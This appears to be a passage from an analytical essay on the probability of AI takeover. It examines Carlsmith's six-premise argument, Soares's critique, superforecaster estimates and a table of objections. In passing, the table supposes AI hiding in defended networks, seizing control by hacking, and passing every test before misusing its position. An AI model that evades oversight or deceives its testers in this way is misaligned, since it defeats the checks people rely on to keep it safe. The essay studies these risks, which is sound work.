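Defenders can answer many ceiling objections by pointing out that their argument requires only a few superhuman abilities. They are right, but lowering the threshold makes the first premise more likely and also makes the fifth less likely.

Suppose a weaker definition raises the first premise from 65% to 90% and lowers the fifth from 40% to 29%. The product is 5.2%, almost the same as before. The 29% comes from a short calculation that leaves the other premises unchanged:

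1. The stronger systems arrive in 65% of cases and would succeed in 40% of those, which makes 26% of all cases.
2. The weaker definition adds another 25% of cases, in which only weaker systems arrive.
3. If the weaker systems almost never succeed, the success rate under the new definition is 26/90, or 29%.

If the weaker systems succeed one time in ten, the rate is 28.5/90, or about 32%, and the product rises to 5.6%. The looser definition raises the estimate by counting a danger that the stricter one left out, without making the world more dangerous.

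A defender who raises the first premise to 90% but leaves the fifth at 40% gets 7.1%, which is two percentage points too high because it treats weak systems as though they were as likely to succeed as strong ones. Critics make the opposite mistake and get too low an estimate, 3.7%, if they combine the 65% chance of strong systems with the 29% success rate that includes weak ones.

Real forecasts also depend on the threshold. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the answers superforecasters gave in May 2023, when Good Judgment asked them to assess Carlsmith's premises. They gave an 80% chance that systems meeting his threshold would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. They put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, which implies 1.25% if his threshold is met. If AGI arrived by 2070, they put the chance of catastrophe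 by 2200 at 6%. The later deadline explains some of the difference between 1.25% and 6%, and the greater capability of AGI probably explains some too. Carlsmith doubts that his definition differs enough from AGI to justify so large a gap between the 80% and 40% estimates.

Current AI systems may already meet Carlsmith's threshold, but according to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said they can't cause humanity to lose control.

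### Whether many premises make the result too low

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are much too small. He writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step of an argument. If they give each step a probability of about 50%, an argument with *n* steps gets about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between these figures, mostly reflects the number of steps.

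He also tried the method himself, and got 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises. Both versions describe roughly the same event, so the extra premises seem to have lowered his answer even though he was on guard against the effect.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
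| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters' premises multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. This gap may not be further evidence of the bias, because multiplying medians can produce such a gap without it. Suppose three forecasters assess two premises. The first gives them 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% each. Their own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median forecaster's estimate is 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and those medians multiply to only 4%.

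Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several separate things to happen, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging that prediction should consider each part, because treating it as a single claim would hide how much it requires. He also made this point in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe contains at least three distinct claims: the systems will be built, making them safe is a real problem, and people will fail to solve it in time.

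Carlsmith's own three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is only a weak check, since he already knew his earlier answer and tried to keep the figures consistent. The researcher Rohin Shah chose his own numbers for Carlsmith's argument without looking at the originals. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% and later thought 4% was more accurate. Shah used the same structure, so his result doesn't address Soares's objection either.

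Soares makes a better point about how the premises are connected. If the first few surprising steps of an argument come true, whoever predicted them was probably right about something that also makes the later steps likely. The connection is clearest between the fourth and fifth premises. An AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage against human resistance is probably formidable, and Soares thinks few systems could do that much harm but no more. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered raising his probability for the fifth premise.

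Critics could also easily count one objection twice, because the fifth premise is conditional on the fourth. Suppose someone doubts that AI can gain power and therefore cuts the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 10%. The product falls to 0.8%. If they then cut the fifth to 5% for the same reason, the product falls to 0.1%. But the fifth premise concerns only cases in which AI has already gained enough power to do enormous damage, so the first cut already accounts for most of that doubt.

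Soares adds that survival can also require several things at once. Humanity might need 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. If they always survived with all three and half the time otherwise, the chance of survival would be 61%.

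This dispute is a good reason to distrust the 5%, and Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound. It matters less for comparing objections, because cutting one premise's probability by a quarter cuts the product by a quarter whether the product was 5% or 50%, provided the other probabilities stay the same.

### The objections compared

On present evidence, none of the objections defeats the takeover argument, although a few would if their strongest versions were true. Evidence about AI's abilities may also change fewer minds than expected. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither sceptics nor worried forecasters saw progress in many AI capabilities as a strong reason to change their views. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while worried forecasters cared more about whether researchers could make AI safe.

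| Objection | What it limits | Effect on the estimate | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has many dimensions | The meaning of "smarter than humans" | Rejects the word | Proof that AI can't surpass people on a dimension every route needs |
| Every intelligence is specialised | The breadth of a single system | Rejects the word | Specialised systems that nobody can combine |
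| Human-like AI is intractable | Learning by imitating people | Rejects the word "human-like" | A sound proof that also covers trial and error on tasks such as hacking |
| Nobody can model a mind | Responses to new situations | Lowers it slightly; the strongest version would defeat the argument | Agents that keep failing whenever human opponents change tactics |
| AI abilities are only loosely correlated | Inferences from one ability to another | Lowers it for routes that need several abilities | Measured correlations between mathematics, persuasion and planning |
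| General intelligence would question harmful goals | Harmful goals in reflective machines | Lowers it for those machines only | Signs that skill at strategy always brings such reflection |
| Human persuasion is near its limit | AI's lead at persuasion | Lowers it slightly; text experiments count against it | Face-to-face tests, and tests against people's own interests |
| Human forecasting is near its limit | AI's lead in foresight | Lowers it slightly | A contest on the same questions with the same information, as Good Judgment proposes |
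| Hackers can't keep control of the internet | Takeover by hacking alone | Lowers it, mainly for sudden takeovers | AI that stays hidden in well-defended networks for months |
| Self-improvement will slow down | The speed of AI progress | Lowers it, mainly for sudden takeovers | Successive doublings of ability that take less and less time |
| AI has poor research judgement | Invention without human direction | Lowers it while the weakness lasts | Agents that choose and complete original research unaided |
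| Physical experiments take time | The speed of new weapons and factories | Lowers it, mainly for sudden takeovers | Simulations that replace most physical tests |
| Copies coordinate badly | The advantage of numbers | Lowers it | Large teams of agents that cooperate reliably without instructions |
| AI is too unreliable for long plans | Success over many steps | Defeats the argument from numbers if errors stay common; otherwise lowers it | Agents that complete hundreds of steps without a serious error |
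| AI can't plan over long periods | An ability every route plausibly needs | Defeats the argument if AI stays far below human level; otherwise lowers it | Agents that run open-ended projects for years against competitors |
| People will use AI too | AI's lead over its opponents | Lowers it while people still contribute and their AI is loyal | Important fields where removing the people raises output |
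| AI depends on human labour | Control that lasts | Lowers it, mainly for forecasts with an early deadline | Robots that maintain power stations and chip factories |
| AI has no authority | People's obedience | Lowers it, mainly for sudden takeovers | Governments or armies that put AI in command |
| Organisations test AI before trusting it | The power people hand over | Lowers it | A system that passes every test and then misuses its position |
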